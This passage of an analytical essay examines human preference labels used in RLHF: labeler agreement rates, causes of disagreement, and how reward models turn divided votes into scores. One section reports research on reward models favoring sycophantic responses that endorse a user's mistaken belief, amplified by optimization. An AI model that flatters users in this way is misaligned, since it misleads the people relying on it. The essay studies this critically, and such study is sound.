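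On the single-model summaries from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched a labeler slightly more often than another labeler did, but less often than a majority vote did, so it still fell short of the ceiling. By the same calculation, the ceiling for those pairs could be as high as 80.5%, almost ten points above the reward model's accuracy.

### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

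The held-out labelers in the first InstructGPT test agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, 4.7 points more than the training labelers did. This is odd, because the researchers had worked closely with the training labelers and had screened them partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels.

Chance is the only explanation we can check from the published figures. The gap is more than four standard errors if the margins are 95% confidence intervals, as elsewhere in the paper, and still more than two if they are single standard errors. However, the researchers don't report how many held-out labelers there were. If there were only a few, the rate could depend heavily on who they were, and the margin might not reflect that.

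The two groups may have judged different responses. Most of the training comparisons were between responses from models trained only on demonstrations, and those responses probably tended to be similar in quality. The held-out labelers helped evaluate the finished models, which ranged from GPT-3 to the largest InstructGPT. Larger differences in quality would make agreement easier, and in the 2020 data agreement varied by more than 4.7 points depending only on which pairs were compared. The paper doesn't specify which comparisons went into each rate, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

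Instructions could also have played a part. The training labelers had different priorities when producing training data than in the final evaluations. If their 72.6% agreement rate combines both kinds of label, some of the disagreement may come from the change in instructions. Held-out labelers who worked only on the final evaluations would have had a single, fairly detailed set of rules. Under those rules, a more helpful response could beat a more truthful one only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice.

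Finally, the labelers themselves may have differed. The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content across many topics and cultural groups, which might have brought together people with more varied views. Or the unscreened labelers may have relied on a simple cue, such as length or fluency, which would raise their agreement without improving their judgments.

Agreement between the two groups would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports only agreement within each group. If training and held-out labelers had the same underlying tendencies on the same comparisons, the two groups should have agreed with each other about 74.8% of the time. A much lower rate would suggest different standards. The 77.3% figure shows that unscreened people could agree among themselves, but not that they agreed with the training labelers.

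### New contractors with shorter instructions

Nakano and colleagues changed both the people and most of the instructions. They hired contractors who had never seen the regular labelers' detailed criteria.

The new contractors compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more useful to the person who asked. Their instructions were to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The researchers removed all references from WebGPT's answers to make them look more like the Reddit ones.

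The contractors preferred the best version of WebGPT to the Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting a tie as half a preference. This version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the detailed criteria had therefore picked answers that also appealed to people who didn't know the criteria and couldn't see the references. An earlier system had done worse against the Reddit answers, with people preferring its answers only 23% of the time.

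But Nakano and colleagues gave several reasons not to rely too much on the 69%. Contractors could still have noticed differences in style, and the instruction not to follow links may have counted against Reddit answers that contained them. Facts are hard to check without references. Many questions had received only a few low-effort answers, and people who post on the forum often want an original explanation, which the criteria didn't reward.

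The regular labelers preferred the same version of WebGPT to answers written by the project's human demonstrators 56% of the time. We can't tell from these two rates whether the new contractors were more lenient, because they compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit answers instead. Having the regular labelers judge those same pairs would have isolated the effect of changing the people and instructions.

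### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on a new kind of text, not on new labelers. The models, trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, predicted which of two news summaries a labeler would prefer. Both summaries came from a single model trained on news. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with a single labeler and with a majority vote of at least three labelers. Margins are one standard error.

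| | Single labeler | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 80.0 ± 6.1% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 64.8 ± 1.4% | 82.5 ± 5.9% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 62.4 ± 1.4% | 57.5 ± 7.7% |

The larger reward model predicted a single labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller model, but the table lists that figure for length.) By the calculation above, the noise ceiling could be from 66.9% to 79.1%, so we again can't tell from this match how much the model missed.

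The result is less impressive because always choosing the longer news summary beats guessing by 12.4 points, three quarters of the larger reward model's 16.5-point advantage. On comparable Reddit pairs, the same rule was right only 54% to 57% of the time. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a Reddit summary by shortening it, the larger model chose the improved version about 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. This bias may have helped the models on news, where labelers tended to prefer longer summaries.

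However, the reward models matched the majority vote over 20 percentage points more often than the length rule did, so length isn't the whole explanation. The test seems to have used only about 40 comparisons, judging by the percentages, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Labelers' preference for longer news summaries was also partly reasonable. On average, they rated the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the dataset's shorter reference summaries 5.54. The researchers examined 20 cases where labelers had strongly favored the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

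Training on these preferences also improved news summaries. A model trained with feedback on Reddit posts scored 5.25 on news, compared with 4.41 for a model of the same size that had only imitated Reddit users' summaries. A third model, trained on news summaries, scored 5.40, but its summaries were about 70% longer. The project's own labelers gave all these ratings, after some changes to their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether new labelers would have agreed.

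### What the held-out labelers still shared

InstructGPT's held-out labelers came through the same two vendors as the labelers who produced its training data, and the five groups in the second test consisted of those training labelers. Of the 19 training labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The held-out labelers may have had a similar background.

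The held-out labelers also probably received much of the same instruction as the training labelers. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about what is known, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors. Held-out labelers who read the same guidance might reward this answer even if someone who wanted to know what would happen might find it annoying.

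More than 96% of the data was in English. The test requests came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, but who belonged to the same population of OpenAI customers as those who had. For most of the project, OpenAI selected its customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks. The labelers hadn't written the requests, so they had to guess what these customers wanted.

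Ouyang and colleagues called their experiment preliminary. They wrote that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Wider populations

PRISM, a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, covered 1,500 people from 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that what people want from AI systems is subjective and depends on context. This is a reason to doubt that the choices of about 40 contractors would carry over everywhere. It doesn't show how much accuracy a reward model would lose, since people with different preferences may still choose the same response in most comparisons.

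Chua and colleagues had 20 people in Malaysia judge AI responses to 107 prompts on locally relevant topics, with three people per prompt. Each person marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted more than one response. They argue that choosing a single winner hides answers that are valid from different cultural or historical viewpoints. For example, Malaysia's independence could date from 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

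The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of responses. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. A person can also accept two responses and prefer one of them, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would disagree about which is better.

Neither study tested a reward model on people unlike those who trained it, so neither shows that InstructGPT's result extends to wider populations. The safest reading is that the result applies to people hired and instructed in much the same way. On some topics, different groups can hold opposite majority views. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite, 73% of Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups, while 65% of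 respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A reward model trained only on the first group's views could predict the second group's choices on this issue less accurately than random guessing.

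## Causes of disagreement found by relabeling and later study

Ziegler and colleagues argued that honest labelers can disagree because each choice combines several judgments. When every summary has a flaw, careful people weigh accuracy, coverage and style differently.

The ambiguity also made bad labelers hard to catch, because a careless choice can look like an unusual but sincere one. The researchers often labeled outputs themselves to check a model's progress, knowing they would at least try to do it honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing those judgments. They made one exception, for a count of how many summaries were accurate, which is a narrower question than which summary is best.

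Their proposed remedy, asking labelers to describe a summary's faults or suggest a correction, would make it easier for labelers to agree. But to train a reward model, someone would still have to decide which fault was worse. That decision would move from the labelers to the researchers, who could make it once and write it down.

*DMoERM* (2024) describes an experiment close to this proposal. The researchers randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to writing tasks into two groups. For one group, three annotators gave only their preferences. For the other, annotators first scored five qualities (fit to the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content, and logic) and then gave an overall preference. Agreement was significantly higher on the separate qualities than on direct preferences, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall preference. The scoring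 may have made people read more carefully, which would reduce mistakes. It may also have led them to combine the criteria in the same way instead of using their own weightings.

### Close pairs and forced choices

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest. The same team judged both, so the drop is unlikely to come from a change in who was judging. Some researchers may still have clearly preferred one summary in a hard pair. Two decent summaries may differ only in what they leave out, and the choice can then depend on small differences in standards that never matter on an easy pair.

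Relabeling Anthropic's data gives a better idea of how much near-ties matter. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 comparisons, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Two students judged each comparison and could say that neither response was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

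The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time and chose opposite responses 19% of the time. On the other 22%, one student had a preference and the other didn't. "No preference" made up 20% of all answers, so both students must have given it on about 9% of comparisons. That leaves 50% on which both chose the same response. When both had a preference, they agreed about 72% of the time (50 out of 69). OpenAI's labelers agreed at the same rate in 2020, also with ties excluded.

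If the students had no such option and guessed whenever they saw no difference, they would have agreed on the same 50% plus half of the remaining 31%, or about 65%. That is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and labelers, though the match could be a coincidence because the students were different people with different instructions. Still, near-ties could account for most of the gap between Anthropic's rate and OpenAI's if Anthropic's 63% includes comparisons on which someone had barely any preference.

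### Asking the same person twice

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic papers from 2019 to 2022 reports how often labelers agreed with their own earlier answers. That rate would help separate unstable answers from lasting differences between people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preference signal in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects. The objection was fair about each person's consistency, but it overlooked that both projects had measured agreement between people.

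An earlier machine translation project measured labelers' agreement with themselves and with each other. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 14 university students compare pairs of English translations of German sentences. The students judged 100 of the 400 pairs twice, in separate parts of the task, and could answer that they had no preference. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa, averaged 0.51 between a student's first and second answers but was 0.24 between students.

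The gap of 0.27 roughly measures stable differences between the students. Their self-agreement was 0.49 short of perfect, which measures how much individual students changed their answers. By this estimate, about a third of the disagreement between students came from stable differences and two thirds from changed answers.

When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most consistent students, agreement between them rose to 0.39 and their average self-agreement to 0.73. Dropping the less consistent students removed a good deal of noise, and stable differences between the remaining five then accounted for just over half of their disagreement (0.34 out of 0.61). The exact split is unreliable because these students were chosen for their high consistency scores, which luck tends to inflate. Some of the stable difference may also reflect how readily each student answered "no preference".

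The students said the hardest part was telling apart translations that were similar or similarly bad. This is consistent with near-ties causing some of the instability. The researchers had selected pairs that differed in quality according to an automatic measure, so randomly chosen pairs might have produced even less consistent answers.

People also change their minds about responses to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared a response that used personal details they had supplied with one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response on 68% of pairs. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

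Switching to "about the same" the second time counted as a change, so the 68% isn't directly comparable with rates that leave out ties. But differences in values between people can't explain the other 32%, because the test compares each person only with their own earlier answers. If people are this inconsistent about what they themselves want, we should expect some inconsistency from labelers who judge on behalf of a stranger.

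Dsouza and Kovatchev's students labeled Anthropic's data in two formats at different times, which partly tested whether labelers were consistent with themselves. They chose between the two responses to a prompt, and they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's ratings favored the response they had not chosen 12% of the time, while two different students made opposite choices 19% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.50 between one student's choices and ratings, 0.40 between different students' choices, and 0.38 between different students' ratings.

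These figures imply some stable differences between students. Corrected agreement between one student's choices and another's ratings can't exceed 0.39, the geometric mean of 0.40 and 0.38. A student's self-agreement across formats was at least 0.11 higher than that. Agreement on choices was 0.60 short of perfect, so stable differences probably explain at least a sixth of the disagreement. They could explain much more, because the change of format also makes people look less consistent than they are.

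Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded instead that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual comparisons. Students disagreed sharply on mostly different comparisons in the two formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the two sets were identical. However, random errors would also produce a low overlap, since they fall on different comparisons each time. Repeating the task in the same format would have shown how much of the change came from the format.

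### Mistakes, and what a committee of models can find

For about a quarter of Anthropic's labels, Yeh and colleagues found that few or none of eight reward models agreed with the labeler, but not all of these labels are mistakes. The models had to score one response higher even if neither was better, so they would often split on near-ties, and the human label would sometimes match the minority by chance. In one such comparison, someone asked which breed of dog is the smallest, and neither reply helped. The labeler chose the one in which the assistant said it didn't know over the one in which it asked whether the person had a particular type of dog in mind.

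If all eight models disagree with a label, that is stronger evidence against it, but it isn't equivalent to eight independent judgments, because the models' training data may contain the same biases. The disagreement also can't show whether the labeler made a mistake, held a minority view or noticed something the models didn't detect. Agreement between the models and a label doesn't prove the label is correct either, because the people and the models may share a bias.

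Yeh and colleagues therefore asked three people to relabel 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of support among the models. The annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their answers. The researchers then sorted three kinds of unreliable data by cause. Each column in the table adds up to 100%. The "all models opposed" column covers only comparisons where most of the new annotators also rejected the original label.

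| Cause | All models opposed | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Answer depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some labels were clearly mistakes. One person said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The original labeler preferred a reply that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. But the eight models unanimously opposed only about 7% of the labels. Even if 64% of those were clear mistakes, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The labels that some models supported surely include other mistakes, but the table gives no reason to think that these explain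 most of the disagreement.

When the new annotators disagreed with one another, the researchers almost never attributed the disagreement to a mistake. In some cases the right answer depended on who was asking, as when one reply suggested going shopping and another suggested the zoo. In others, annotators had different criteria, with some preferring a direct answer and others a follow-up question. Annotators with different thresholds saw the same strengths and weaknesses but disagreed about how much they mattered. For example, two replies failed to give useful tips for cooling down, but some annotators thought one was better worded. Such cases are hard to distinguish from near-ties.

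The comparisons about harmlessness were less reliable by this measure. At most three models supported the label on 39% of them, compared with 21% of those about helpfulness. Annotators often judged both replies bad, for instance because both explained how to kill birds or cheat on an exam. A labeler who has to pick one may choose arbitrarily or based on a trivial detail. Asking more people to choose would not fix the problem, but a "both are bad" option would at least record it.

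### Requests with more than one good answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two newer datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, marking which response was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair, rating the two responses separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

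A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The larger shares are less telling than they look, because a group of four often contains someone who makes a mistake. Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it 83% of the time, which gives 72% agreement between two people. The chance that four annotators are not unanimous is

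1 − (0.83⁴ + 0.17⁴) = 0.52

With three annotators it is 0.42. Random error alone could therefore produce more divided pairs than Zhang and colleagues found. Pairs where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses are better evidence that they hold opposed standards, though an annotator who misreads a response can also feel strongly about it.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, with fairly good agreement (a kappa of about 0.6). A pair could be assigned several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

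| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

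An underspecified request can make either response a reasonable choice. When a person told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, the model introduced itself in character in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. Annotators had to guess which the person wanted. Another person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. This request was clear enough, but annotators could still disagree about how much advice to give.

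Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The examples make this plausible, but the counts don't establish it, because pairs that annotators agree on also differ in length and format, and we would need to know how often. The study also didn't ask annotators to judge the same pairs again, so some of these disagreements could be near-ties between a long answer and a short one.

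### Unsettled preferences and contested values

Some labels may not reflect a preference the labeler held before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer a "non-attitude" if the person has no real opinion, and a "constructed preference" if the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. They also distinguish "measurement artifacts", such as answers from someone who misunderstood the task, and genuine preferences, which should stay much the same over time and across different wordings.

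The researchers looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets of ratings. One of them, PRISM, contains some identical exchanges that the same person rated more than once, and the researchers found 44 cases in which those ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator rated a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggested that the response could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind.

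These proportions apply only to cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all preference labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on judgments about content. Ghafouri and colleagues counted inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they thought such exchanges gave people nothing to have a preference about.

PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful prompts were. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across such pairs, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Wording could change people's judgments, although some people may have found the technical language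 hard to follow.

The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, and when the researchers removed them, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Treating unstable answers as harmless noise is therefore risky, but the flips don't show that the new verdicts were right. Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close votes. And someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

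Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted little or none of the inconsistency, so a project couldn't solve the problem by screening out a particular type of person. It would have to repeat some questions and see whose answers changed.

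Wu's experiment with comparisons from Anthropic's data suggests another kind of instability. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two responses and then explain each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected response on that page and presented it as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, chose a response that mentioned Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

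People's failure to notice a swap weakens their explanations as evidence of why they chose a response, which matters for studies that ask annotators for reasons. People who explain a choice with both responses still visible are less likely to defend the wrong one. Missing a swap doesn't mean that the original choice was arbitrary, because people no longer had both responses in front of them and had little reason to suspect a trick.

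Disagreement over contested values differs from both kinds of instability because people on each side may hold their views firmly. In MultiPref, safety concerns were a cause of disagreement in 16% of diverging pairs, and different ways of refusing were a cause in 20%. The HelpSteer2 sample had no examples of either. How much labelers disagree over values therefore depends heavily on which requests a dataset contains. The counts don't show whether people who disagreed about a refusal would give the same answers a week later.

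### Biases that studies of disagreement miss

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement only in pairs that divided people, so their sample would miss a bias that everyone shared. Their finding that people often disagree about length is therefore compatible with most people being biased toward longer responses.

The best evidence of shared bias in the early data is still the disagreement between labelers and researchers over copied summaries in 2019. Yeh and colleagues' relabeling of Anthropic's data could in principle reveal a similar disagreement, because their annotators were new. But these annotators, like the original labelers, used their own judgment of what was helpful or harmless, so any widespread bias could have affected both groups.

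### How far the later findings apply to 2020–2022

The summarization data should contain less disagreement over what a request means, because every prompt asked for the same thing. Refusals are also rare in it. Labelers did have to make trade-offs between coverage, accuracy and brevity, as expected from Ziegler and colleagues' account. Differences over length probably mattered less than in MultiPref, where one answer could be several times as long as the other, and the 2020 researchers had also taught their labelers how to make these trade-offs.

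InstructGPT's data resembles MultiPref and HelpSteer2 more closely. Labelers had to guess what customers wanted from varied requests, so underspecified requests and differences in taste are likely causes of their disagreement. But none of these studies relabeled InstructGPT's comparisons, and the share of disagreement due to each cause could have been quite different. InstructGPT's responses came from weaker models, so they should contain more errors and fewer pairs of fluent answers that differ mainly in style. Its labelers also had rules for weighing helpfulness against harm, which would have prevented some disagreements over values.

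The evidence for Anthropic's data is direct, but later annotators couldn't know what the original labelers had wanted from their own conversations. Wu's participants matched the original labels only 56% of the time, and this missing context may explain part of the low rate. Relabeling by strangers will tend to make the original labels look less reliable than they were. A fairer test would have asked the original labelers to relabel their own conversations after a few weeks.

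## What a reward model learns from divided labels, and whether that is misspecification

A reward model has to turn labelers' choices into one score per response, whatever the reason for their disagreement. It is usually trained on a single label for each comparison, with no information about who gave it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a kind of election, in which the training procedure settles conflicts between labelers by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

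A model is misspecified when its assumptions don't match the process that produced the data. The pairwise loss assumes that the share of labelers who prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If no set of scores reproduces the actual shares, the reward model is misspecified in this statistical sense. Critics of RLHF often have a broader complaint, that the labelers' choices may be the wrong target even if the scores reproduce them perfectly.

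### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose a share P of labelers would choose response A over response B if nobody slipped, and that an accident reverses each label with probability e. A's observed share then consists of its supporters who answered as they meant to and B's supporters who slipped:

observed share = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

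Random mistakes weaken a majority without reversing it, as long as the error rate e is below one half. With e at 20%, a true share of 90% becomes 74%, and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A true share of 60% becomes 56%, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

Accidental labeling errors can make a reward model misspecified in the statistical sense, because they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A deserves two points more than B, and B two points more than C. Without errors, 88% of labelers choose A over B, 88% choose B over C, and 98% choose A over C. With 20% of labels reversed, these shares become 73%, 73% and 79%. The first two imply gaps of about one point each, which would put A about two points above C, but the third implies a gap of only 1.3. No three scores fit all three shares. The best-fitting scores still rank the responses A, B, C, so this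 misspecification doesn't change their order.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general result. Suppose a labeler's valuation of a response is the average among labelers plus a random deviation, drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. Under mild conditions, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons then ranks responses by their average value. The guarantee no longer holds if labelers' valuations vary more for some kinds of response than for others.

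### A shared bias survives any number of labels

If the error rate e exceeds one half for some type of comparison, the factor 1 − 2e is negative and the learned ranking reverses. When 83% of labelers make the same mistake, the reward model learns to score the worse response about 1.6 points higher. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze one suspected bias, a preference for responses that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any response any score, which rules out scarce data and a weak model as causes. They consider pairs in which one response endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. When some set of scores fits the labelers' choices exactly, the reward model gives endorsements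 a higher average score than corrections if and only if the log-odds of choosing the endorsement, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

The condition averages log-odds, so lopsided votes count heavily. Suppose labelers compare ten endorsements with the same correction. They prefer each of nine endorsements to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, 2% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −3.89 for the tenth, so the average is slightly below zero. Light training on these scores would slightly reduce the model's tendency to endorse the mistake, but strong optimization would increase it, because nine endorsements still score higher than the correction.

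Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more responses increased endorsement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

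The experiment shows a bias in reward models but doesn't establish that labelers caused it, since a reward model can also generalize badly from sound labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward agreement with it. Anthropic's labelers worked this way, while InstructGPT's mostly judged responses to other people's requests. Nobody has used the two datasets to test the conjecture.

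### A split vote becomes a small gap

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when labelers have differing standards. A 55–45 split between two responses becomes a score gap of 0.20 points, compared with 2.20 for a 90–10 split. The gap is the same whether 55% of labelers firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B, or everyone finds the responses nearly equal and leans slightly toward A.

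Anthropic's 2022 paper provides evidence that trained reward models' scores reflect how labelers split. To test calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, the researchers grouped test comparisons by score gap and counted how often labelers had chosen the higher-scored response. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning labelers chose the higher-scored response a little more often than predicted.

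Calibration is measured on average over many comparisons, so it can hide errors on individual ones. Suppose a model predicts, for each comparison in a group, that 55% of people will choose the higher-scored response. If everyone chooses it on half of the comparisons and only 10% of people choose it on the other half, the model is perfectly calibrated for the group but wrong about every comparison. Anthropic's test had only one label per comparison, so it couldn't detect this.

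The result also applies only to text like the training data. Anthropic's researchers wrote a comparison in which someone asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward models strongly favored a fluent explanation with subtle errors over an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The researchers thought this might be because the models had trained only on machine-written responses. They also found that scores became unreliable when reinforcement learning pushed them much higher.

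### Optimization turns a lead into a landslide

A small gap in the scores can become a large difference in what the language model writes. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by

e^(β × score gap)

where β measures how strongly training favors high scores over staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either response, and labelers split 55–45. With β at 1, the trained model writes A 55% of the time, which matches the split. With β at 5 it writes A 73% of the time, and with β at 20, 98% of the time. The 45% who preferred B almost never get it.

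Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a case where three of five people prefer one response. They think it fairer to produce that response 60% of the time and the other 40% than to ignore the minority. This makes sense for gift suggestions, but less sense if the minority has overlooked a factual error, since the model would then repeat the error 40% of the time. The gap in scores is the same in both cases, so someone has to find out why the labelers disagreed before choosing between these policies.

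### Scores on pairs that divided people

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority's label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 unseen examples from each dataset. The gap between the scores was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even for models trained on every annotator's label.

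In one set of results, reward models learned to predict HelpSteer2 ratings combined across annotators. The higher-scored response led by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 where they had significant preferences for opposite responses. Skywork-Reward, a large public model, favored one response with an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% even on pairs that most annotators called ties.

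Training on every label made the models less confident, even on pairs where all the labelers agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the higher-scored response fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all labels. The models seem to have learned that people often disagree without learning very well which pairs they disagree on.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to distinguish divided opinion from consensus. However, chance alone could divide four annotators on about half of all pairs, even if every pair were equally easy to judge. The best possible predictions would then have the same confidence for unanimous and divided pairs.

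Another of their experiments shows that luck alone doesn't explain the divided labels. They trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, so a wide range could signal disagreement. These models distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Some of the division was therefore predictable from the text, in a pattern the standard models had not captured.

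### How one score can overrule a majority

With three or more responses, a reward model can even rank a response first when most labelers prefer another. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every labeler is consistent and nobody makes a mistake. A wins both of its pairwise comparisons by 60 to 40.

Now suppose labelers judge each pair 100 times. A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 100 = 140, and C wins 40. The scores that minimize the loss are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores rank B first, and they misstate all three votes:

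| | Labelers' choices | Predicted from scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B's unanimous win over C raises B's score, which also raises B's predicted wins against A. The loss reaches its minimum when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A's predicted wins, for example, are 42 + 78 = 120, which matches its actual total. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so a response with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. Ranking candidates by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count.

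Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of votes, with five people choosing among three colors. They object that the outcome depends on an option that shouldn't matter. A would have scored higher than B if labelers had compared only those two, but adding C, which is nobody's first choice, reverses the order without changing anyone's opinion of A or B. They argue that a model should give the answer the majority prefers.

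There is also a case for B, because every labeler ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and they relay the standard criticism that this can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. Neither A nor B winning would be a calculation error, and more labels would not settle which outcome is right.

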